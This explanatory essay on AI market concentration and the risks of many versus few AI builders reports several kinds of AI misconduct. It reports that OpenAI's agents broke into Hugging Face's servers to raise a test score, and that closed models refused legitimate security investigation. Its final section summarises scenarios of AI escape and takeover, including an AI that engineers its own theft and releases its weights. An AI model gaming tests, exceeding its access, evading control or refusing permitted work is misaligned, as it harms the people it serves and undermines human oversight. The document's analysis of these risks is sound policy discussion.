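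K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 896 sub-networks, and it uses only 16 at a time. Moonshot also changed how attention works and how information passes between layers. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model* reports Moonshot's claim that the changes let K3 turn extra compute and data into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. Moonshot had already built its own software infrastructure, Mooncake, because it was short of chips.

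Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, thought that Moonshot's research on architecture, data and reinforcement learning had made up for a lot of its compute deficit. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind concluded that a small laboratory with good judgement could train a frontier model even if it couldn't afford to serve one to customers. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought that distillation alone couldn't explain the results. Mowshowitz agrees that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to the results but doesn't come close to explaining them fully. These are informed opinions, and two come from employees of a competitor with no obvious reason to flatter Moonshot.

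K3's results were very uneven, though.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Web interfaces, rated by users | 1,679 | 1,631 |
| Office tasks, on a private test | 1,543 | 1,574 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (expert mathematics) | About 39% | Close to 90% |
| Exploiting flaws in a web browser's engine | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Steps completed in a 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 |

K3's results on the office tasks are the best evidence that it wasn't simply tuned to public tests. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that only Claude Fable 5 did better, though K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. The figures for web interfaces and mathematics come from The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

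The last two rows come from a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models. The leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 browser tasks and K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, so the public would not have got the same performance from them.

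K3 could replace a closed model in a lot of everyday work, but its weakness in cybersecurity is worrying for anyone who hopes followers will restrain the leader.

K3 contradicts Epoch AI's analysis less than it first appeared to. Epoch AI had said distillation could bring a follower very close to the frontier in general ability with several times less compute. Raschka put K3 95 days behind when its weights came out, while Mowshowitz put it at least four months behind and most likely six. Its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, so K3 looks more like a follower staying about as far behind as before than one about to take the lead.

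Moonshot may also have had more compute than its critics assumed. Patel points out that Chinese companies could easily rent chips outside China, though the new American export rule has since made this harder. Part of the improvement came from building a much larger model, which Mowshowitz considers a good decision but one that Moonshot can't repeat soon.

K3.1 Pro also suggests that compute still matters. Moonshot's Kimi site describes it as K3 with substantially more compute used in the later stages of training, mainly for reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot seems to have caught up partly by using more compute in training, as the leaders do.

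Still, K3 is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the compute argument, that a developer's compute budget more or less determines its rank. An earlier Moonshot model, K2.5, matched xAI's Grok 4 about six months after Grok 4's release, with roughly a ninetieth of the training compute by Epoch AI's figures. The Grok 4 figure is speculative, but a ninetyfold difference leaves plenty of room for error. Epoch AI also thinks xAI used its compute inefficiently, so the comparison suggests that good research can make up for a large compute deficit against an inefficient developer, but not necessarily against the best one.

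Moonshot has since published K3's weights, a technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model efficiently, so richer developers can use its improvements too.

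## Whether a technical lead becomes lasting market dominance

In September 2023, the first draft of *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) described GPT-4 as the clear technical leader. The paper reports that at the end of that year, ChatGPT took 39% of spending on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), and Microsoft's AI products, which also ran on OpenAI's models, took 30%. Google had 7%. The revised version, written 14 months after the first draft, describes competition as fierce and reports that 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4.

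A lead of a few months brings lasting dominance only if customers stay after rivals catch up, or if the leader earns enough from it to pay for developing the next lead.

### What might keep customers from leaving

Korinek and Vipra expect economies of scale to be large, because a model costs a lot to train and much less to run. Suppose training costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $50 a year. A company with 10 million customers then spends $150 on each in the first year, one with 100 million spends $60, and one with a billion spends $51. The smallest company is at a severe disadvantage, but the largest has little advantage over the second largest. Ordinary software gains more from scale because an extra copy costs almost nothing, whereas AI uses chips for every answer. About a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on serving users.

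Network effects, which make a product more useful to each person as others join, helped a few companies dominate social media, but they are much weaker in AI. Korinek and Vipra point out that someone using ChatGPT gains little directly when somebody else signs up. The main exception is the data users generate, which has diminishing returns.

Switching costs depend on what the customer is buying. Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that these costs are minimal for a business that only sends requests to a model, because routing tools let its software change supplier easily. The leading models are also similar, so Narayanan and Kapur expect competition to push prices down towards the cost of running them. Lambert thinks businesses are somewhat less likely to switch, since many set up an open-weight model once and never replace it.

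Products built around a model are harder to leave than the model itself. Narayanan and Kapur's most worrying example is the "digital worker", an AI agent that joins a company's teams and gradually learns how they do things. If the company can't transfer that knowledge to another product, it effectively can't replace the agent. Narayanan and Kapur consider Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, perhaps the first digital worker from a major AI company.

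Suppose a rival's product would save a company $1 million a year, but switching to it would cost $3 million. Switching pays off only if the rival's product stays better for more than three years. When the best model changes every few months, few managers would take that risk. Rapid turnover among models may therefore protect whichever vendor got its product installed first.

AI companies have a strong motive to seek this protection. Narayanan and Kapur cite projections of $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure investment by the early 2030s. Recovering that investment over five years at a 5% profit margin would take $16–32 trillion of revenue a year, and the upper figure is about a quarter of the world's annual output. Business software, by contrast, has kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because it is hard to replace. However, their argument relies on parallels with other industries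 rather than measurements of how often AI customers leave.

Control of distribution can also outlast a technical lead. Microsoft's 30% share in 2023 came from selling OpenAI's technology to its existing customers. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) warns that companies could shut out rivals through default settings, exclusive deals and bundling. But Google already had a dominant search engine and a popular browser when its share was only 7%, so distribution seems to help most when the product is good enough.

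### How many companies the market can hold

Even if customers could switch freely, high fixed costs might leave them few companies to choose from. The economist John Sutton (2007), in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, a book first published in 1991, studied this problem in twenty food and drink markets across six countries. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, give the simplest version of his model:

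N = √(S/F)

N is the number of companies that can survive, S is the market's total yearly sales, and F is each company's yearly fixed cost. The model assumes that the companies are identical and that customers spend the same total whatever the price. Each company therefore gets 1/N of the sales. Competition lowers profit margins, so each company keeps only 1/N of its own sales after running costs, which leaves it with earnings of S/N². New companies enter until those earnings only just cover F.

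| Total sales | Fixed cost per company | Companies that fit | Sales per company | Left after running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | 10 | $10 billion | 10%, or $1 billion |
| $400 billion | $1 billion | 20 | $20 billion | 5%, or $1 billion |
| $400 billion | $16 billion | 5 | $80 billion | 20%, or $16 billion |

In the second row, sales quadruple and the number of companies doubles. In the third, the companies spend more to win the bigger market, and only five survive. Sutton's main point was that companies choose part of F themselves. Once a market is large enough, a better product attracts so many customers that each company has to keep raising its spending on research or advertising to match its rivals.

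This fits AI well. In early 2026, Anthropic was spending about $12 billion a year on compute for training, research and its own use of its models. If every competitor had to spend that much, sales of $108 billion would support three companies, and ten would need sales of $1.2 trillion. The calculation leaves out research staff, and Anthropic's spending has risen since. Korinek and Vipra argue similarly, without the formula, that rising costs reduce the number of companies a market of a given size can support, while better models make the market bigger. They say it is unclear which will happen faster. They think rising costs helped push the start-ups Inflection, Adept and Character.ai into deals with larger companies in 2024. Microsoft, for example, hired most of Inflection's staff and paid $650 million for a licence.

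Evidence from other industries mostly supports Sutton. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, confirmed most of his predictions across many markets. In *The Decline and Fall of the European Film Industry*, Bakker describes how European producers at times supplied half the American market in the 1900s, before spending on films escalated as that market grew. By 1920 European films had almost disappeared from America, and eight surviving companies went on to dominate the international industry.

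High fixed costs can also keep companies in a market. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* examined 31 chemical products and found more producers in markets where more of the cost was unrecoverable, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. This is probably because leaving is expensive. An AI company with ten years of compute contracts might likewise stay when the formula implies it should leave.

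### What a free architecture would change

Publishing an architecture lowers F only by the cost of discovering it. If that cost were a third of the $1 billion in the first row, F would fall to $667 million and the market would support 12 companies instead of 10. For the market to support 20, F would have to fall by three-quarters.

Even the two extra companies might not survive. All the competitors save the same $333 million, and any of them can spend it on a bigger training run to attract the others' customers. If they all do, F returns to $1 billion and the market again supports ten companies. Customers then get better models from the same number of suppliers. Ford and Stern show that customers can be better off in such a market, because quality generally rises much faster than price.

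Continual sharing could have a much bigger effect. *Managing Spillovers* (Senyuta and Žigić, 2012) extends Sutton's model so that part of each company's improvement leaks to every rival. If doubling quality costs four times as much, the paper's formula gives the following limits, however large the market becomes.

| Share of each improvement that leaks to every rival | Most companies the market can hold |
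|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 40% | 8 |
| 50% or more | No limit |

The one-off cost of entry doesn't affect these limits, because it becomes trivial once sales are large enough. Publishing an architecture once mostly reduces that cost, so it would hardly change how many companies a huge market could hold. Requiring developers to share every improvement as they found it might change that number a great deal. The model also implies that the market becomes more concentrated when an architecture turns extra spending into quality more effectively, because companies have a stronger incentive to outspend their rivals.

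Companies can resist leakage, though. In Senyuta and Žigić's model, when companies can pay to protect their knowledge, more leakage can lead them to protect it more, and the limit on the number of companies returns. AI developers did something similar when they stopped publishing their architectures. Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring developers to disclose architectures again and to give outsiders prompt access to their most capable tools, subject to safety considerations.

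### Who profits when the technology is open

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025), in *Old Moats for New Models*, doubt that openness by itself produces much competition. They build on the economist David Teece's 1986 theory that to profit from an invention, an inventor needs both a way to stop others copying it and complementary assets, meaning whatever else it takes to turn the invention into something people will buy. If anyone can copy the invention, the profit goes to whoever owns the scarce complementary assets.

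Synthetic insulin is one of their examples. Patents on its formulation ran out more than twenty years ago, yet Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market because of their brands and distribution. For AI, Azoulay and colleagues list six complementary assets:

- compute for training
- the capacity to serve users
- safety procedures
- influence over the tests that compare models
- private training data
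- feedback from users

A few companies already supply most of some inputs that AI developers need. The OECD cites estimates that in 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, and three companies had 74% of the market for cloud computing. These companies can profit from a free architecture no matter who designs it.

Azoulay and colleagues used the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights to test the effect of openness. By the end of that year, 30% of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups were based on LLaMA or its direct descendants. But people kept adopting the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so openness produced many new models without taking the market away from the leaders.

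Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for lasting openness might be a "rogue" technology giant that gave its models away to weaken its competitors, as Google did with the phone operating system Android. Android made smartphones cheaper and gave app developers a much larger market, but few companies entered the market for operating systems. They also warned that Meta, the obvious candidate, might change its mind, and its closed model Muse Spark suggests that it did.

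Their prediction that a few companies would dominate the market has held up fairly well. They were less accurate in expecting the winners to come mainly from the established technology giants, though they allowed that newcomers might win if success depended on new kinds of assets. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the top by using rented chips to build products that customers wanted.

### One winner, a few or many

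Below the frontier, competition has grown quickly. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. It also tracks which models offer the best quality at each price. The number of developers with a model in that group rose from two to eight in three years, and models typically stayed there for only a few months.

The OECD's quality-adjusted price index also fell, by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or roughly by half each year. Customers' bills did not necessarily fall, because an agent may use far more text per task than a chatbot does. If it uses ten times as much text at a fifth of the price, the task costs twice as much.

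The technical lead has repeatedly passed from one company to another. Cloutier and colleagues describe OpenAI and Google competing for first place on reasoning tests during 2025, while Anthropic concentrated on making Claude the default tool for programmers. By late 2025 the main contest was between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Those two companies have since released a new model every 51 days on average, compared with an average gap of 213 days between releases in the early years of language models.

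Anthropic's rise is the clearest evidence that sales don't simply follow test scores. Its annualised revenue has grown by more than $65 billion since the general release of Claude Code in May 2025. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on tests by Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, but they say Claude was more reliable in use. Although Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the same kind of tests, the firm still prefers Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around its models.

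Complete market shares are hard to find, but the available figures show that revenue is much more concentrated than technical ability. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* quotes a report by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, as saying that these models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4% of the revenue. If so, closed models earn about 12 times as much for the same amount of work. The 4% excludes what users gain from running a free model themselves, so it doesn't show that open models create little value.

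The most capable models may keep the profitable work while cheaper ones take much of the volume. Suppose the better model makes two fewer mistakes in every hundred tasks. If each mistake costs $500 of an engineer's time, the better model is worth an extra $10 per task. If the task is sorting emails and a mistake costs ten cents, it is worth only an extra fifth of a cent per task, and the customer will probably choose the cheaper model. Interconnects predicts a similar split, with closed models serving professionals who constantly bring new problems and open models taking over repetitive automation.

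The leader has to keep earning this premium. Once an open model can do a task well enough, the price of that task falls, and the leader needs to find harder work that only its model can do. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model but less than five to match Opus 4.5. A leader now has less time to turn each advance into a product that is hard for customers to leave.

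The market therefore looks like a small group of leaders with many competitors below them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are still in that group, and none has been able to keep the others out. Publishing the transformer probably helped create this competition, but it didn't give all 47 developers a comparable share of the money.

Competition in AI may still end with one winner. Korinek and Vipra note that many digital platforms went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before the weaker companies gave up and one or a few survivors made monopoly profits. Narayanan and Kapur think the frontier will stay competitive, and worry more about customers getting locked into products. They consider runaway self-improvement by an AI highly implausible, so their forecast gives little reassurance to anyone who takes that possibility seriously.

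Open developers may run out of money first. Interconnects predicted that Chinese open-weight laboratories might have trouble raising funds as early as late 2026, and that their models would show the effect three to nine months later. If several of these laboratories stopped releasing models, customers could keep using those they had already downloaded. But those models would fall further behind with each release from the leaders, who could charge more for whatever the old models couldn't do.

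## Whether a world of many builders would last, and its dangers

Suppose the open developers do find the money, and fifty institutions around the world run AI systems of about equal ability, much as OpenAI's founders hoped. Nobody could dominate at first, but the balance might not last. Some people also think a world of many builders would be more dangerous than a world with one winner.

### Whether the balance would hold

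Bostrom found it "quite problematic" to argue for openness on the hope that many AIs would restrain any one that escaped control. Having many AIs doesn't guarantee that any of them will serve people. He pointed out that modern humans have always competed with one another, yet this did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them.

AIs built on one published design might also share a flaw. Suppose ten institutions each run a powerful AI, and any design has a 10% chance of a flaw that lets the AI escape control.

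| | Ten independent designs | Ten copies of one design |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one AI escapes | 65% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten escape | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

Copying one design makes an escape less likely, but if one happens, nobody has a sound AI to contain the rogue. Independent designs are much safer if nine sound AIs can contain a rogue one, but more dangerous if a single rogue can do irreparable harm. Publishing an architecture pushes the world towards copies of one design (the right-hand column). The shift would probably be partial, because developers would still choose their own data and training recipes, and the flaw might lie there. Bostrom expected openness to produce more developers but more similar AIs, and couldn't tell whether overall variety would increase.

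AIs might also form coalitions. Bostrom thought that advanced AIs might coordinate in ways people can't, and that one AI or a group of them might make a breakthrough big enough to end the balance. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes how a coalition could form. In its scenario, three American companies are within a month of one another in AI development. An AI at one of them has developed its own goals and lets Chinese hackers steal it, then joins forces with China's leading AI. After the US government shuts it down, it releases its own weights to the world. More than a dozen governments start using it because they fear American domination more than they distrust the AI. The two AIs eventually bargain with an American AI that is still loyal to people, and humanity ends up with a quarter of the universe.

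The story is speculative, and Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group published it, found its politics a bit too fast and too optimistic. But it plausibly explains what holds such an alliance together. Each AI would like to cooperate until it can seize power alone, so the alliance lasts only while neither can. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) goes further with a conjecture, still unproven, that some conflict is unavoidable if even one of several AIs has an incentive for confrontation.

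Governments could misjudge the balance of power too. Spies can count missiles, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI capability is hard to measure and existing tests are imprecise. Two states might go to war because each thinks it would win, and one might not know that the other had already broken into its computers. A state might also strike early if it expects a rival's AI to find its nuclear submarines. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such plans, even if a superintelligence devised them. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unjustified fear could still make a state quick to attack in a crisis.

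The best case for a lasting balance relies on law as well as rivalry. Bostrom describes a world in which AIs with different goals compete for customers, as companies do, and none can seize control alone or with allies. He doubts that this would last without a state strong enough to regulate the AIs. Without one, people might have to seek safety by siding with whichever powerful coalition looked likely to win, as small principalities did in seventeenth-century Europe. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes institutions through which people, the state, companies and AI systems would check one another, and which could revoke powers given to AI.

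Such institutions would need a state that could still overrule companies that have very powerful AI. That state would hold much of the power that dispersal was meant to keep anyone from holding, so its courts and voters would have to be able to restrain it. Nuclear deterrence offers some encouragement, because rival states have avoided nuclear war for decades. But only nine states have nuclear weapons, and weapons can't be copied as files the way AI models can.

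### Less room to slow down

A balance among developers could last and still be dangerous. Bostrom supposes that developers can finish the controls on an AI only after the rest of it works, and that doing so takes six months. A developer with a year's lead could wait and stay ahead, but one with a rival two weeks behind would lose the lead to somebody less careful if it waited. A large lead would also help if the safe version of an AI worked but ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, because the leader could use the slow version for a while and try to negotiate limits on the fast one.

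More builders also make it likelier that at least one is reckless. If each of *n* builders has an independent chance *p* of going ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that somebody does is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 2%, the chance is about 10% with five builders, 64% with fifty and over 99.9% with five hundred. Real decisions aren't independent, since a frightening accident or a strict law could make everyone more careful. The formula also assumes that every builder can reach the dangerous level at about the same time. If limited compute keeps most of them a year behind, the leaders have a year to prepare defences.

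Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, a short essay for the research group AI Impacts, described the conditions under which compute would not hold them back. A very large number of people might be able to build unsafe AGI before anyone could build a safe one if:

- safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI
- progress depends on software more than on compute
- individuals can afford rapidly growing amounts of compute, and unsafe AGI needs only a modest extension of known methods
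- organisations can't keep software secret for long

These conditions needn't all hold at once. Bergal also considered a case in which somebody builds a safe AGI first, but that system can't protect people from unsafe ones built later.

In 2020, small teams were reproducing impressive results with far fewer resources than the large laboratories had used. Bergal's scenario doesn't fit today's frontier models well because they cost too much to train, but it would fit the cheap, brain-like AI that Byrnes expects. It would be easy to give many people access to such a design, and almost impossible to withdraw that access later.

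Events in 2026 showed how hard it is to slow AI development even with few builders. OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident forced OpenAI to pause training, and that Altman said developers might have to pace their progress so society could adapt. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Willison.

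AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might prefer a general slowdown, but each gains by continuing, whatever the others do. According to Fudan University, Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown in June and said that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less. Fifty institutions in different countries would probably find it harder to agree on a slowdown than a handful of companies would.

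But competition can also improve safety. Rivals have a reason to look for faults in one another's systems, and customers may pay more for a reliable one. Outsiders with access to a design may notice dangers that its developers prefer not to see. Bostrom considered this a benefit of openness, and he thought sharing safety techniques was almost unambiguously good. An AI Futures Project author adds that having more companies at the frontier makes it more likely that at least one will build an AI people can trust.

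The timing of publication matters too. Bostrom suggested that an idea published many years before advanced AI would probably have spread anyway by the time it became dangerous, so publishing it does little harm. Publishing the last missing piece of a general-intelligence architecture would be riskier, because it would narrow the gaps between developers just when one of them might need to stop.

### Attack and defence

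Bostrom's most general worry is that some technology will make destruction much cheaper than protection. Suppose a microbe that could devastate the natural environment were cheap to make and very expensive to guard against. In a world with many independent powers, someone would probably release it eventually, by accident, in a war or as blackmail. Preventing this would require reliable control over everyone who could make the microbe.

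Supporters of open weights expect wide access to help defenders. The companies behind the Microsoft letter concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can recall a released model. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Hugging Face, for example, used open-weight models during the OpenAI break-in. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that leading closed models had refused to help the company's investigators because their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack.

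The record of misuse so far is hard to interpret. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says that most documented criminal activity has involved closed models. That may be partly because their developers can see what customers do. Anthropic, for example, discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned the accounts. If someone did the same with a private copy of an open-weight model, its developer would probably never know.

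Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026) reports that two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, spent 293 days studying open models running on internet-accessible computers. They found hundreds with their safeguards removed. They could read the operators' instructions to about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those instructions could enable harm. These figures measure the opportunity for misuse, not how much harm occurred.

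In October, Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, which many criminals could afford. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) points out that finding a way into a program is only one step of an attack. Some people had predicted disaster if criminals got a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Lambert thinks GLM-5.3 is that good, yet more than a month after its weights were released, there was little public evidence that much had changed. By the end of October, after a wave of serious software flaws came to light, he still largely held this view but was "nervous about it". A month or two is a short test, especially when defenders are working unusually hard.

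Even a good outcome in cybersecurity might not carry over to biology. A company can release a software fix within days, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that protecting people from an engineered virus would take years at best, while a capable enough model might help an attacker move quickly. He wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in this debate, but the proposal would cover its own models too.

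Nearly all this evidence concerns finished models. Publishing only an architecture would carry much less risk of misuse, as long as it was expensive to train.

### One project or several

Many of these dangers would shrink if there were only one builder. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project closely tied to the US government with several competing projects.

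| | One Western project | Several Western projects |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | No Western rivals, but China might speed up in response | Pressure to rush, which regulation might reduce |
| Concentration of power | Few outsiders able to detect or resist abuse | More independent centres of power, and wider access to AI services |
| Protection against theft | More resources and fewer security systems to defend, but a more tempting target | More security systems to defend, though the government could help |

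Forethought considers it very unclear whether a single project would be better or worse overall, but guesses that it would probably be worse because it would concentrate power. With no competitors, the project would have little reason to sell its best AI to anybody. A small group inside it might also make the AI secretly loyal to them, and few outsiders would have the expertise to detect this. The project could have strict rules against this, but Forethought asks what would stop it from ignoring them once it was powerful enough, whereas a company that has to compete for customers can't escape competition so easily.

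*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a single controller could permanently fix values that much of the world rejects. Bad rules and bad leaders usually lose power eventually because others can resist them or do better, which nobody could do under a permanent monopoly.

Forethought's conclusion depends partly on its estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AIs with the wrong goals is below 10%. Someone who thought the chance was 50% might accept much more concentration to reduce it. Forethought also lists ways it could be wrong about the facts. For instance, regulation might fail to restrain several projects, or China might be unable to speed up.

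The comparison is between one project and several, so it gives only limited support to publishing an architecture, which could lead to hundreds. Five developers might be able to expose one another's abuses and still be few enough to negotiate a pause. Forethought suggests that governments could require the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. That would limit its lead without making its strongest model available to everyone.

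### Disagreements about facts and values

Some of the disagreement is about the factual question of whether defence is easier than attack. If it is, the other builders can contain a reckless one, and the case for wide access is strong. If attack is easier in even one important field, such as biology, the number of builders matters a great deal. The answer could differ between fields and change as AI improves.

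People also disagree about whether many builders could coordinate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that controls built into hardware could help states assure one another that their AI projects won't upset the balance of power or undermine anyone's nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues think AI might help monitor such agreements. Inspectors can at least find and inspect large data centres, but they would have nothing obvious to look for if a published architecture needed only a few ordinary chips. Publishing a design disperses AI more effectively if the design is cheaper to train, but this also makes any agreement among the builders harder to enforce.

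Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making body at the highest level. That body could in principle represent everybody, so a singleton doesn't have to mean rule by a small group. He thought openness would make both a singleton and a takeover by a small group less likely. He welcomed the lower chance of a takeover, but feared that without a singleton the world might be unable to solve its worst problems.

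Even people who agreed on every probability could still make different choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prospects are as follows.

| | Few builders | Many builders |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that humanity survives | 90% | 80% |
| Chance that an ordinary person shares in the benefits if it does | 20% | 90% |
| Overall chance that this person benefits | 18% | 72% |

Someone who cares most about the survival of future generations would prefer few builders, while someone who cares most about people alive today might prefer many, because an ordinary person's chance of benefiting is four times as high. Bostrom notes that an advanced civilisation's resources could be so vast that getting a tiny share would matter far more to a person than increasing that share. People alive today also have more reason to want fast progress, since almost 1% of them die each year. Bostrom judged that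 a closer race looks negative on net if the aim is to minimise the risk to humanity's whole future.

Caring about future generations doesn't settle the matter, though, because a permanent dictatorship might count as survival in the table and still destroy most of what made survival worth having. Forethought also takes a very long-term view, but it leans towards several projects because it gives this possibility a lot of weight.
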